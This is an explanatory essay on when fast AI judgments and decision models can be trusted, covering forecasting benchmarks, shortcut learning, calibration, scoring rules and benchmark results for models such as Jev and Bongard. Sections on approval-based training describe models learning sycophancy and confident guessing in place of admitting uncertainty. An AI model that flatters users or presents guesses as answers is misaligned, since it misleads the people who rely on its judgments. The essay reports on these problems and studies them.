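
### Outcomes that are hard to predict

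Share prices and elections have causes, but the information available beforehand may not help much in predicting them. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), Li, Li and Cong gave models 3,000 yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and asked for a probability based on the question alone, without searching. They graded the answers by Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better.

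On the roughly 1,500 later questions, a forecaster who always gave the overall share of "yes" results would have had an error score of 0.216. Four Claude models, all since superseded, scored between 0.183 and 0.192, only 11% to 15% lower. A calibrated forecaster with those scores would have a correlation with outcomes of 0.33 to 0.39.

Even this result may overstate how well some of the models forecast. The later questions resolved from June 30, 2025 onward, but the listed training data for three models ended between July 2025 and January 2026, so they could have seen some of the answers. Claude Opus 4.1 gives the cleanest test because its data ended around March 2025, and it also had the best score.

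AI systems that research a question before answering now forecast about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, and the latter gap is well within chance. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found probable parity on a separate benchmark in July. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) treats the matter as settled for traditional questions but leaves open how far this success extends to other kinds, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

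These results show that near-term events contain more usable regularity than the Polymarket scores suggest. They don't show that a model can find it without reasoning, because the typical system in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) is a leading model inside a program that takes it through a long research process.

The evidence on share prices is thinner. One founder told Alexander that their system was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed to cancel out the market's overall movement. Alexander believes it, partly because the system had beaten prediction markets by similar margins, but accepts that it could be luck. If the result holds, share prices don't reflect every public cue. But trading on such a cue tends to destroy its predictive value, so a cue that was valid last year may no longer be. Li and colleagues' later questions included only 14 on finance,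 too few to support a conclusion.

Nobody can yet score a 2026 system on a 25-year political forecast. The human record suggests that accuracy will depend on the question, since specialists did far better at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons than changes to borders.

### Cues that hold in training and break in use

Suppose nearly all of a company's past refund requests came through one web form, which added the line "Order reference" to each message. A model trained to identify refund requests from those messages could score well by finding that line and ignoring what the customer wrote. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. If the company redesigned the form and removed the line, the model's accuracy would drop sharply, even though the customers' words would be just as informative. *Distribution shift* is the broader term for any difference between the cases a model was trained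 on and the cases it is used on, and it can cause errors even without a shortcut.

Chess allows a controlled test because researchers can change the positions while keeping the rules the same. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network like the one from 2024, but first removed from the training data every position with an unusual set of pieces, such as three white queens. They then compared the network's moves with Stockfish's.

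| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| More pieces of one type than in training | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Artificial boards with up to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

Part of this decline comes from how performance was measured. A shuffled starting position allows many good moves, so missing Stockfish's top move means little, and the network's choice was usually still in the top ten. With three queens, too, there may be dozens of ways to win. The network handled a milder shift well, on puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces where only one move is good. It matched Stockfish on 67.7% of these, compared with 70.5% of ordinary puzzles.

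Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the model couldn't adapt to the artificial boards. Yet nine in ten of its moves there were legal, so checking only for legal moves would have missed most of the failure. A model that sorts support tickets could fail the same way after a product launch, by returning valid categories that no longer fit the tickets.

### How to estimate validity before trusting a model

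If the right answer is a matter of human judgment, such as how rude a message is, two people can rate the same cases independently. Suppose their ratings correlate at 0.64, and their errors are independent and equally large. The expected correlation between an outside judge's ratings and either person's is then at most $\sqrt{0.64}$ = 0.8. Noisy labels limit decision models' benchmark scores in the same way. Low agreement may only mean that the instructions were vague, which is easy to fix. High agreement can also mislead, because two clinicians with the same training may share the same mistake. Where a real outcome exists, such as whether the customer accepted a refund, it is a better standard than agreement.

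Another approach is to try several methods and see how well the best one does. Monroe and colleagues trained networks to predict which move a human player would make. Increasing the network from 5 million to 79 million parameters raised accuracy only from 55.4% to 57.1%. Showing it the seven previous positions helped substantially, but extending that to 31 brought no significant gain. This suggests that little more is predictable from those inputs, though a new cue could still help. Earlier researchers, for example, improved their predictions by training on an individual player's games. The best score so far is therefore only a lower bound on validity. Validity can also differ between questions in the same field, since the board determines the best move but leaves the human's move much less certain.

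An evaluator should also test the model on cases from after its training data ended, and compare the result with a simple baseline such as the overall share of "yes" answers. Testing on later cases guards against memorized answers and reveals cues that are becoming less reliable. But later cases can still repeat the training data. Ruoss and colleagues took their test games from the month after their training games, and 14.7% of the test positions still appeared in the training set, mostly because players repeat popular openings.

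The remaining test is to change one cue and see whether the answer changes. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024), a network gave its highest probability, 37%, to a pawn move that trapped a white rook. When Monroe and Chalmers removed the white pawn that made the trap work, the probability fell to 4.76%. This is only one position, but it is the right kind of evidence that the network had used the relevant cue. For the refund model, the evaluator would instead delete the "Order reference" line, which should barely matter, and check that the answers stay almost the same.

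Ding and colleagues tested a small relative of their decision model by changing the deciding fact in synthetic questions. Every change moved the model's probability in the right direction, but its accuracy was only 69.8%. To judge well, a model must therefore respond to the deciding fact and also give it enough weight.

### Low human skill doesn't prove low validity

Kahneman and Klein inferred from experts' failure at political forecasting that the task has low validity, meaning that it offers few reliable cues. This kind of inference is even riskier when a model makes the judgment, because a network trained on millions of cases can combine cues too faint for a person to notice. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work that reliably identified individual chess players from just a few of their games.

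When a slow and powerful method fails at a task, the task may still have a regularity that a model can pick up without reasoning. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Stockfish, the strongest available searcher, examined 11 billion positions and judged its side to be winning easily. Their network, without searching, gave 92.8% to the only move that would save the draw and put the chance of a draw at 76%. The game was drawn. They picked it as a striking example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

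Conversely, a task that people do well may not suit a model. The nurses who recognized infections could see the infants, whereas a model that reads the infants' charts has only what someone wrote down. The relevant $R_e$ is the one calculated from the model's inputs.

If a model outperforms people by using a pattern of faint cues that nobody can name, nobody can tell by inspection whether the pattern is a real regularity or a shortcut like the line in the web form. Tests on later data and tests that remove cues matter most in these cases.

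## What practice and feedback has the model had?

Kahneman and Klein's second condition for trusting intuition is long practice with quick, clear feedback. Language models get far more practice than any person, but the feedback measures different things at different stages of training. The first stage scores how well the model predicts text. Later stages may score whether people like its answers or whether the answers pass an automatic check. The scoring usually stops once a company deploys the model. A fast judgment meets the second condition only if some stage scored that kind of judgment and gave accurate judgments the best scores.

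### Predicting text

In *pretraining*, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text. The feedback is immediate and unambiguous because the text contains the right token. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.5 results in a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 results in a penalty of 4.61. Large models do this for trillions of tokens.

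However, the grade depends on what somebody wrote, not on what happened. If a training document blames a bounced payout on the bank when the real cause was a mistyped account number, the model still gets the lower penalty for predicting "bank". Kalai and colleagues list such errors in the training text among the reasons models state falsehoods. Their explanation of why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models has the same limit. If a model gives too much probability to a group of statements, scaling that probability down lowers its average penalty, so training tends to remove the mismatch. But this makes the model match how often people write something, which can differ from how often it is true.

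The strongest argument that pretraining gives a model practice in judgment is that text records many outcomes. A model that predicts the last line of a medical case report gets feedback on how the patient fared, provided the doctor recorded it accurately. But text covers outcomes unevenly. Doctors publish unusual cases, and people rarely write about support tickets that were sent to the right team.

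### Earning approval

After pretraining, developers commonly ask people to compare the model's answers. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model learns the same bias.

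The same process can teach a model to flatter people, which researchers call *sycophancy*. If people rate answers higher when the answers agree with them, the model is rewarded for agreeing even when they are wrong. A support manager who writes "This isn't a refund request, is it?" may then get a different judgment from one who asks neutrally.

The damage depends on how much raters can detect in the time they spend. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a student looking for video lectures. Clicks and likes mostly reflect snap judgments, but the student would rather have the opinion of someone who had checked the lecture's sources. Raters would mark down an inaudible lecture either way, but they would catch the mistakes in a polished one only by checking it carefully.

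Where raters do know the answer, approval can improve accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### Checkable answers and the incentive to guess

In mathematics and programming, software can often check a model's work by comparing the final answer with a known one or running tests on the code. Training on rewards based on these checks, called *verifiable rewards*, comes close to the conditions in which people develop skill, because the feedback is quick and concerns the task itself. It can still teach a bad habit, depending on how the results are scored.

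Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If the model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ points on average, which beats abstaining even when $p$ is 0.01. Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. A developer who tunes a model to do well on those tests is therefore also training it to present guesses as answers when it could say "I don't know".

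They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns, on average,

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one with an 80% chance would gain 0.2.

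Changing the reward changes what models do. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with full credit for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. Afterward, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in one factual test, and its accuracy on those it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Out of every 100 questions, it went from roughly 22 right and 78 wrong to 18 right, 27 wrong and 55 unanswered.

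On its own, that reward would give "I don't know" a perfect score on every question, although the trained model did not always reply that way. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) treats the credit for abstaining as adjustable. A moderate amount reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

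A decision model returns probabilities, so its training needs a reward that makes honest ones pay. The Brier score does this. Let $p$ be the true probability that a ticket is a refund request, and $q$ the probability that the model states. The penalty is $(1-q)^2$ if it is a refund request and $q^2$ if it isn't, so the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The model can't affect the last term, which reflects the uncertainty of the case. The first term reaches its minimum of zero when $q = p$. If the true probability is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while stating 1 gives 0.30 and stating 0.5 gives 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if stating the true probability always gives the best expected score. The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining is also proper.

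A small change to the formula can destroy this property. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between $q$ and the result, rather than the square of that difference. If the true probability were 0.7, stating 0.7 would give an expected penalty of 0.42, while stating 1 would give 0.30. The model would learn to exaggerate its confidence, even though all the feedback it received was correct.

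Right-or-wrong rewards have a similar effect on probabilities. Suppose a kind of ticket belongs to billing 60% of the time and to technical support otherwise. During training, the model picks answers at random according to its own probabilities and earns a point for each correct pick. If its probabilities match the true rates, it will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always picks billing, it will be right 60% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the model's probability for billing toward 100%, above the true rate of 60%.

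Ding and colleagues, who built the open decision model Bongard, derive a correction that subtracts from each reward the probability the model gave its pick. Suppose the model gives billing a probability of 0.6, and billing is correct for 60% of such tickets. A correct pick of billing then gets 0.4 and a wrong one gets −0.6. These average to zero over many tickets (0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0), so training doesn't move the model away from the true probability. On average, the correction has the same effect as training on the Brier score. Ding and colleagues didn't need it to train Bongard, because they could score the model's full set of probabilities directly against the outcome.

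Almeida says that TypeSafe AI trained Jev with "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions", which aims for honest probabilities, while other models are trained for human preference or verifiable answers. The company hasn't published the method, and the aim doesn't guarantee the result. A proper scoring rule gives honest probabilities the best expected score on the training cases, but it can't supply information that the input lacks or make new cases resemble the training cases. Bongard became slightly overconfident on outside tests after one stage of training, although every stage used proper scoring rules.

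### Practice on outcomes

Bongard's training shows how a second kind of practice can improve a model's judgment. The first stage used 27 million judgments with known or estimated answers. The second presented the same content in different forms, such as a question and its logical opposite, and trained the model to represent them internally in related ways. On 14,606 rephrasings that Ding and colleagues had held back, accuracy rose from 75.7% before the second stage to 85.9% after it. On logical opposites alone it rose from 44.8% to 71.1%, so before this stage the model could often judge whether a statement was true but not whether its negation was.

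The gain may have come from the new representations, or from the extra training and more varied examples the model got in the same stage. A short comparison run isolated the effect of aligning the representations. Alignment changed them substantially, but the run didn't show that it improved the model's decisions.

The last stage is closer to learning from experience. Ding and colleagues placed the model in 29 simulated environments, including games, business simulations and computer tasks. At a given point in a game, the training system tried every legal move and either played it forward many times or used an exact solver to calculate its results. The model then learned to predict how likely each outcome was. On a fixed set of 16,992 questions from these environments, it got 64.8% right after this practice, up from 50.6%, and its Brier score improved from 0.482 to 0.289.

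Those questions came from the same environments as the practice, so they don't show how well the skill carries over to others. Accuracy also rose on tests that Ding and colleagues kept out of this stage, from 34.9% to 50.5% on 109 hard decisions and from 56.2% to 62.5% on choosing between a cheap and a strong model. But the stage began with extra supervised examples and changed how the model read questions, so outcome feedback may not explain all of these gains. Ding and colleagues haven't directly tested how well the model judges consequences in unfamiliar environments. They also report that it tends to accept wrong worked solutions, so its practice has made it better at some kinds of judgment than others.

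### Learning from slow judges

A model can learn to make fast judgments from a slower method. The trainer collects many situations, runs the slow method on each, and trains a network to give the same answers in one pass. The slow computation happens during training, so the trained network can answer quickly without it. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues learned this way from Stockfish's searches, and Bongard learned from solvers in some of its environments.

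The slow judge can also be a person, but if checking a lecture takes five hours, nobody can collect a million careful reviews. Evans and colleagues wanted to combine a small number of slow human judgments with many fast ones, which are easier to collect and often roughly right. They asked volunteers to estimate the probability that a statement was true and recorded each person's answer at several points. For questions that called for rough calculation, people had 15 seconds to make a first judgment and about four more minutes to revise it. For claims by politicians, they had 30 seconds at first and then up to eight minutes with a search engine.

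The project collected about 25,000 judgments, but Evans and colleagues concluded that the data had serious limitations. The slow judgments were more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than expected, and the learning methods the team tried couldn't exploit the differences between people or questions. A model gains little from imitating slow judgments that are barely better than fast ones, so before using slow judgments as labels, a trainer should check them against known answers to see how much the extra time improved them.

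The student can also learn its teacher's mistakes. Stockfish misjudged the drawn game that Monroe and Chalmers describe, and a network trained to copy its evaluation would have learned the same error. Exact solvers avoid this problem, but they exist only for fully specified tasks.

### Rare cases

A model with a great deal of practice overall may have had very little with the kind of case it is judging. In 2023, Tom McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on decoding a simple cipher. The procedure is the same whatever the message, but the model succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The same group later found that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was much better overall but still did worse when the output was improbable. Those models are long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the experiments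 showed that a model's good performance on common outputs can hide how poorly it does on rare ones.

Newer models show similar unevenness. Ding and colleagues asked Bongard to identify what a user wanted, from 20 possibilities, in 51 languages. Average accuracy was 77.4%, but in Welsh it was 48%, though the exact figure is uncertain because there were 100 questions per language. A likely reason is limited practice, since there is far less text to learn from in Welsh than in English.

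Eight chat models were also asked to make fair random choices, 40 times each. When asked to roll a ten-sided die, seven of the eight answered "7" at least 95% of the time. The models probably favored the typical answer where the task called for variety; they didn't lack practice with the other digits. On a coin flip, Jev gave "heads" a probability of 0.80, while Bongard, whose training included random processes with exact probabilities, gave 0.500.

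For the refund model, average accuracy could similarly hide poor results on an uncommon product or language. To find out, a company can group test cases by how often similar ones appeared in the training data and measure accuracy separately on the rarest group. Outsiders seldom know what was in that data, so they have to group cases by a substitute, such as how common the language or product is.

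### What happens after deployment

Kahneman and Klein's experts learn on the job, but a deployed model usually doesn't, because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while people use it. If it sends a refund request to the wrong team on Monday, it will send an identical one there on Tuesday, even if a customer complained in between. Even a million tickets give the model no practice unless a developer puts corrections in its instructions or saves them for training a later version.

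Another problem with training on saved outcomes is that the model's own judgments can determine which outcomes anyone sees, as with the hiring manager who never learned how rejected applicants would have performed. Suppose a lender uses a model to screen 1,000 applicants. It accepts 400, of whom 360 repay, so the lender sees a 90% success rate but doesn't know how many of the 600 rejected applicants would have repaid. If the model wrongly rejects everyone with a short credit history, the new data will contain no such borrowers, and the next version may repeat the mistake.

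The lender could learn more by accepting some rejected applicants at random. If it lends to 60 of them and 36 repay, about 60% of the rejected group would probably have repaid, give or take 12 percentage points. The test would cost the lender 24 unpaid loans. In medicine or security, deliberately ignoring the model's warning may risk unacceptable harm.

Bongard's simulated environments avoid this gap because the training system can try every legal move from the same position, including moves the model would have rejected. A lender can't both accept and reject the same applicant and compare the results.

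A judgment can also cause the outcome that seems to confirm it, as when a New York physician predicted that patients would develop typhoid and then infected them himself. Suppose a model flags certain customers as likely to complain, and staff become curt with them. Some will complain because of how they were treated, and the records will make the model look accurate. The company would need to hide the flag from staff in a random share of cases to learn how flagged customers behave without that treatment.

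### Research taste

Feedback in research is slow. A scientist who picks one of two proposals may wait months or years to see whether it was worth pursuing, and usually doesn't find out how the other would have turned out. Researchers call skill at such choices *research taste*.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before discussion, but rose to 68% for revised judgments they held with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points left 92 pairs, with estimated agreement of 77%.

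The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preference on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Fable 5 scored higher, 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to focus too much on how well each proposal answered it. Claude Opus 5.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

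The benchmark has no record of which proposals would have succeeded, since nobody carried them out. A model could lose points by disagreeing with experts who were wrong. The experts get slow and partial feedback on such choices, which may be why they agreed so little at first.

These results fit the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. When Kapoor and colleagues first tested leading AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

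However, skill learned on tasks with checkable answers may transfer to tasks without them. The best evidence for this is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), in which a model proposed experiments on eight AI development problems, and a separate model wrote the code, ran each experiment and reported the result. The baseline for each problem was the best attempt by at least two human experts under the same limits. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn note that AI companies may not yet be training for this skill directly. If they aren't, it came as a by-product of general improvement.

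However, these tasks provided quick feedback of their own. Scoring an attempt typically took less than ten minutes, and the model could use each score to plan its next experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring method on four of the problems. The relative efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the human baseline still came from experts who had seen their scores. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant. The model partly made up for the missing scores by building its own tests, often from public data. This is some evidence of transfer, because the model had to work out for itself what counted as success.

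Yet Opus 5.0 was one of the models that scored near chance on TASTE. If skill at designing experiments with quick feedback carried over fully to judging proposals without feedback, the model should have done better. The skill may carry over only partly, or experts' preferences may be a poor measure of a proposal's quality. TasteVal also doesn't show that models can use the skill in fast judgments, since nearly all the reasoning models ran at their highest reasoning setting.

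Research taste may be several skills. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Feedback may explain part of the difference. A reader can often spot a flaw in a study's design before anyone runs it, but the value of a question may become clear only years later, after other researchers have built on the answer or ignored it.

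## How accurate are fast answers, and does the model's confidence show which are right?

Fast answers can be very accurate on short, familiar decisions. The decision model Jev is right more than 95% of the time when judging whether a film review is positive or choosing the correct answer to a school science question. Its accuracy drops in languages with little written text, on subtle legal judgments, and in games where each move depends on earlier ones. Its more confident answers are usually right more often, but the probabilities it gives can be far from its actual accuracy, too high on some tasks and too low on others.

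### Jev on 37 datasets

Deußer and colleagues sent Jev 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets. The datasets cover more than 200 language varieties and tasks including sentiment, message routing, moderation and exam questions. The researchers wrote one question template per dataset, tried it on 20 examples from separate data, and then kept it fixed. Jev saw no worked examples. The main run took just over five hours and cost $9.15. For comparison, they also collected fast answers to the same requests from two open language models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B.

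| Dataset | What the model decides | Jev's accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Answer to a school science question | 98.8% | 0.005 |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 96.5% | 0.019 |
| HellaSwag | Most plausible continuation of a passage | 95.5% | 0.019 |
| CLINC150 | Which of 150 purposes a request has, or none | 89.5% | 0.025 |
| Banking77 | Which of 77 purposes a banking query has | 79.7% | 0.087 |
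| ANLI | Whether one text follows from another, with deliberately hard cases | 73.9% | 0.102 |
| AfriXNLI | The same kind of inference in 18 languages, 16 of them African | 64.0% | 0.165 |
| Emotion | Which of six emotions a post expresses | 58.5% | 0.279 |

Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 datasets and lower on nine, and it beat Gemma on all 37. Most of its leads over Qwen were small, so an ordinary language model can give fast answers of similar quality.

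Jev did worst at identifying void clauses in German consumer contracts, where 4.9% of the clauses were void. Its F1 score, which combines the share of void clauses a model finds with the share of the clauses it flags that are void, was 0.204 out of 1. A model would get that score if it found half the void clauses and only about 13% of the clauses it flagged were void. Qwen found no void clauses at the default threshold.

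Accuracy also varied widely by language. On a reading test in 122 language varieties, where guessing would give 25%, Jev scored 97.2% in English but 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde. Jev tended to score poorly on a separate topic test in the languages where it had scored poorly on the reading test, which suggests that the problem was the language rather than the task.

Jev was also better at judging what a text is like than whether it is right. Its ratings of the similarity between two sentences had a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings, compared with only 0.37 for its ratings of the correctness of a chatbot's reply.

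### Games and learning from feedback

Deußer and colleagues then had Jev play five text games, choosing one legal action at a time. In blackjack, where the visible cards determine the best move, it chose correctly in 90.0% of its decisions. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean mug in the coffee machine, it finished 35.1% of the games. Qwen finished 54.5% and a hand-written expert program 90.3%. Almost 45% of Jev's steps repeated one of the previous two steps and got the same result, although each request included the full history.

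Jev had a different problem in FrozenLake, a game where the player must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. A move can slide sideways, so the safest move is often into a wall, away from the goal. Jev moved toward the goal in all but 2 of 4,354 decisions and reached it in 13.4% of games, compared with 74.8% for the best possible policy and 6.6% for random moves. Explaining the strategy in the request didn't help, but the failure largely disappeared when each option listed the squares where the move could end. Jev could compare the possible results of moves when given them but didn't work them out from the rules.

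*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested Jev on 24 psychology tasks and found similarly uneven results. One task requires learning from feedback which of three responses goes with each item. Jev was right 89.5% of the time when the request listed earlier trials, level with the benchmark's reference score. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the sorting rule changes without warning and the player has to notice from the feedback. Jev scored 28.5% on this test, compared with 25% for guessing and a reference score of 48.9%. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Hou supplied the trial history in the learning task, while Jev's own choices produced it in the card test.

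### The puzzling mathematics scores

TypeSafe AI lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses, and Jev writes no intermediate steps, so Deußer and colleagues expected it to do poorly on exam subjects that involve calculation. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, Jev scored lower on these subjects (81.4%) than on the others (84.9%). But on MMLU, an English set, it scored higher on them (94.3%) than on the rest (91.3%), including 99.0% in college physics. Both open models scored lower on MMLU's calculation subjects than on its others, and Qwen scored only 74.7% on them.

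Jev might have seen these questions, with their answers, during training. Deußer and colleagues ran two checks for simple kinds of memorization. They moved every answer to a different letter, and Jev still got 94.3%, so it had not just memorized the letters. When they showed only the subject and the options, without the question, accuracy fell to 31.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so Jev could not identify most answers from the options alone.

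Neither check can detect a model that has memorized each question together with the text of its answer. Changing the numbers in the questions would detect this, because the memorized answers would then be wrong, but nobody has yet reported that test. The other explanation is that Jev can do these calculations in one pass, which is hard to reconcile with its 59.6% on C-Eval's high-school mathematics. Deußer and colleagues consider exposure during training the most plausible cause. If they are right, Jev's low calibration error on MMLU, 0.025, doesn't show that its confidence is reliable on new problems either, because a model can be confident and correct about answers it has memorized.

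### Missing regularity or missing practice?

A low score can mean that the text lacks the information needed to settle the question, or that the model hasn't learned to use the information that is there. These are failures of Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, regularity and practice. Training a specialized classifier on labeled examples of the same task can help show which explanation applies. Rafe and Das (2026) did this in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, using DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with under half a billion parameters.

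| What the model decides | Jev | Classifier trained on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a request (150 options) | 91.3% | 95.3% |
| Purpose of a banking query (77 options) | 82.1% | 95.0% |
| Emotion of a post, labeled by its hashtag | 50.4% | 93.8% |
| Emotion of a comment, with labels that raters agreed on | 60.4% | 75.6% |
| Whether a named participant holds power | 60.8% | 58.6% |
| Whether a discussion will turn into a personal attack | 55.8% | 59.2% |

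Training hardly helped on the last two tasks, which are yes/no questions. The text may contain few reliable cues, although a stronger method could find some.

The hashtag task is clearly different. Deußer and colleagues attribute Jev's low score on a similar dataset to noisy labels, but a classifier couldn't reach 93.8% if the labels were mostly noise. The labels followed a pattern that Jev had not learned, though the pattern may reflect how the dataset was made more than it reflects emotion. Two small decision models whose training included the same collection scored about 80% on it but did no better than Jev on the comments whose labels raters had agreed on, so what they learned from that collection applied mainly to one dataset.

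The two conditions therefore explain much of Jev's performance. Jev does well in widely used languages on judgments that resemble a lot of existing text, and badly where text is scarce or the labels follow an unfamiliar convention. But FrozenLake, like chess, is completely regular and still requires calculation. More practice might have helped Jev there, though listing where each move could land solved most of the problem without it. Kahneman and Klein define intuition as recognition, so they never meant their conditions to cover problems that require calculation.

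A model doesn't always need training on a specific task to do it accurately. Gemma-4-31B, a general language model larger than the Gemma in the 37-dataset test, scored 94.2% on the 150-option task without training on its labels, which was not significantly different from the specialized classifier's score. On a set of workflow decisions, such as whether to pay or hold an invoice, Gemma-4-31B scored 74.1% and Jev scored 73.2%, again with no significant difference.

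### How well Jev's confidence matches its accuracy

For questions with a list of options, Jev's probabilities were close to its accuracy overall. Deußer and colleagues calculated an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.028 across 279,925 answers from 22 datasets. But 63% of those answers came from three large datasets, and the average ECE is 0.061 if every dataset counts equally. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets.

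Calibration also tended to be worse on datasets where accuracy was lower, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between accuracy and calibration error (−1 would mean that each less accurate dataset had a larger error). This is partly because a model that is right 99% of the time can be overconfident by at most one percentage point on average, while a model that is right 58% of the time can be overconfident by up to 42. Still, the pooled calibration error of 0.028 is most misleading on the tasks where Jev makes the most mistakes. On the Emotion dataset, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy averaged 28 points.

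Jev's confidence was more reliable for ranking its answers than for estimating their chance of being right. On banking queries, Jev was right 79.7% of the time overall, but 96.3% of the time on the half of its answers it was more confident about. Keeping only the more confident half also raised its ANLI accuracy by 13 points, to 86.9%. On Emotion the gain was about 15 points, but more than a quarter of the confident answers were still wrong. Rafe and Das found a similar contrast between tasks. When they allowed 5% of accepted answers to be wrong, Jev could answer 93% of the 150-option requests but only 13% of the workflow decisions and almost none of the questions about power and personal attacks.

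Jev's confidence was less informative in the games. In blackjack, moves to which it gave a probability of at least 0.9 were the best choice 99.9% of the time, but in FrozenLake, its average confidence was 0.70 when it was right and 0.69 when it was wrong.

### Why 0.5 is a poor default for yes/no questions

Deußer and colleagues found that counting any probability above 0.5 as a yes often gave wrong answers to yes/no questions even when the model ranked the cases well. One dataset asks whether a text contains a prompt injection, an instruction planted to hijack an AI model. Given a random attack and a random harmless text, Jev gave the attack the higher probability about 98% of the time. Yet at a threshold of 0.5, it caught only half the attacks, with no false alarms. The other attacks had probabilities below 0.5, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them.

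Jev's probabilities were instead too high when it answered many yes/no questions about the same text. When the researchers asked about each of 28 emotions or eight kinds of unfair contract clause, Jev gave yes an average probability of 20.9%, but only 4.1% of the true answers were yes. Jev answers each question separately, so its probabilities don't reflect that a comment usually expresses only one or two emotions.

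Choosing thresholds on 1,000 labeled examples raised the F1 score for unfair clauses from 0.50 to 0.75. The best thresholds for emotions were mostly high, with a median of 0.86. Choosing thresholds didn't help with the German contracts, because 0.5 was already the best threshold on the training sample and Jev didn't separate void clauses from valid ones well enough.

Very small probabilities also need care. Jev rounds to two decimals, so a reported 0.00 could mean a chance of nearly one in 200. In several of Hou's tasks, Jev gave zero probability to a response that a person had chosen.

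### Changing the wording changes the answer

The 37-dataset test used one wording per dataset, so it couldn't measure how much the wording mattered. *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with generated cases whose correct answers follow from a stated rule. In one task, a support ticket's priority starts with the urgency of the issue and rises by one level if the customer is angry and by another if they are on the enterprise plan. A polite request to change an email address would be level 1, but an angry enterprise customer's request for the same change would be level 3.

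Rewording this rule without changing its meaning changed Jev's accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points. In a separate phishing-email task, accuracy fell by 23 points when the question became "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?" A small classifier trained on similar cases got every question right under every wording, because it had learned the rule and its only input was the ticket or email. The tasks were therefore learnable, and the variation came from how Jev interpreted the instructions.

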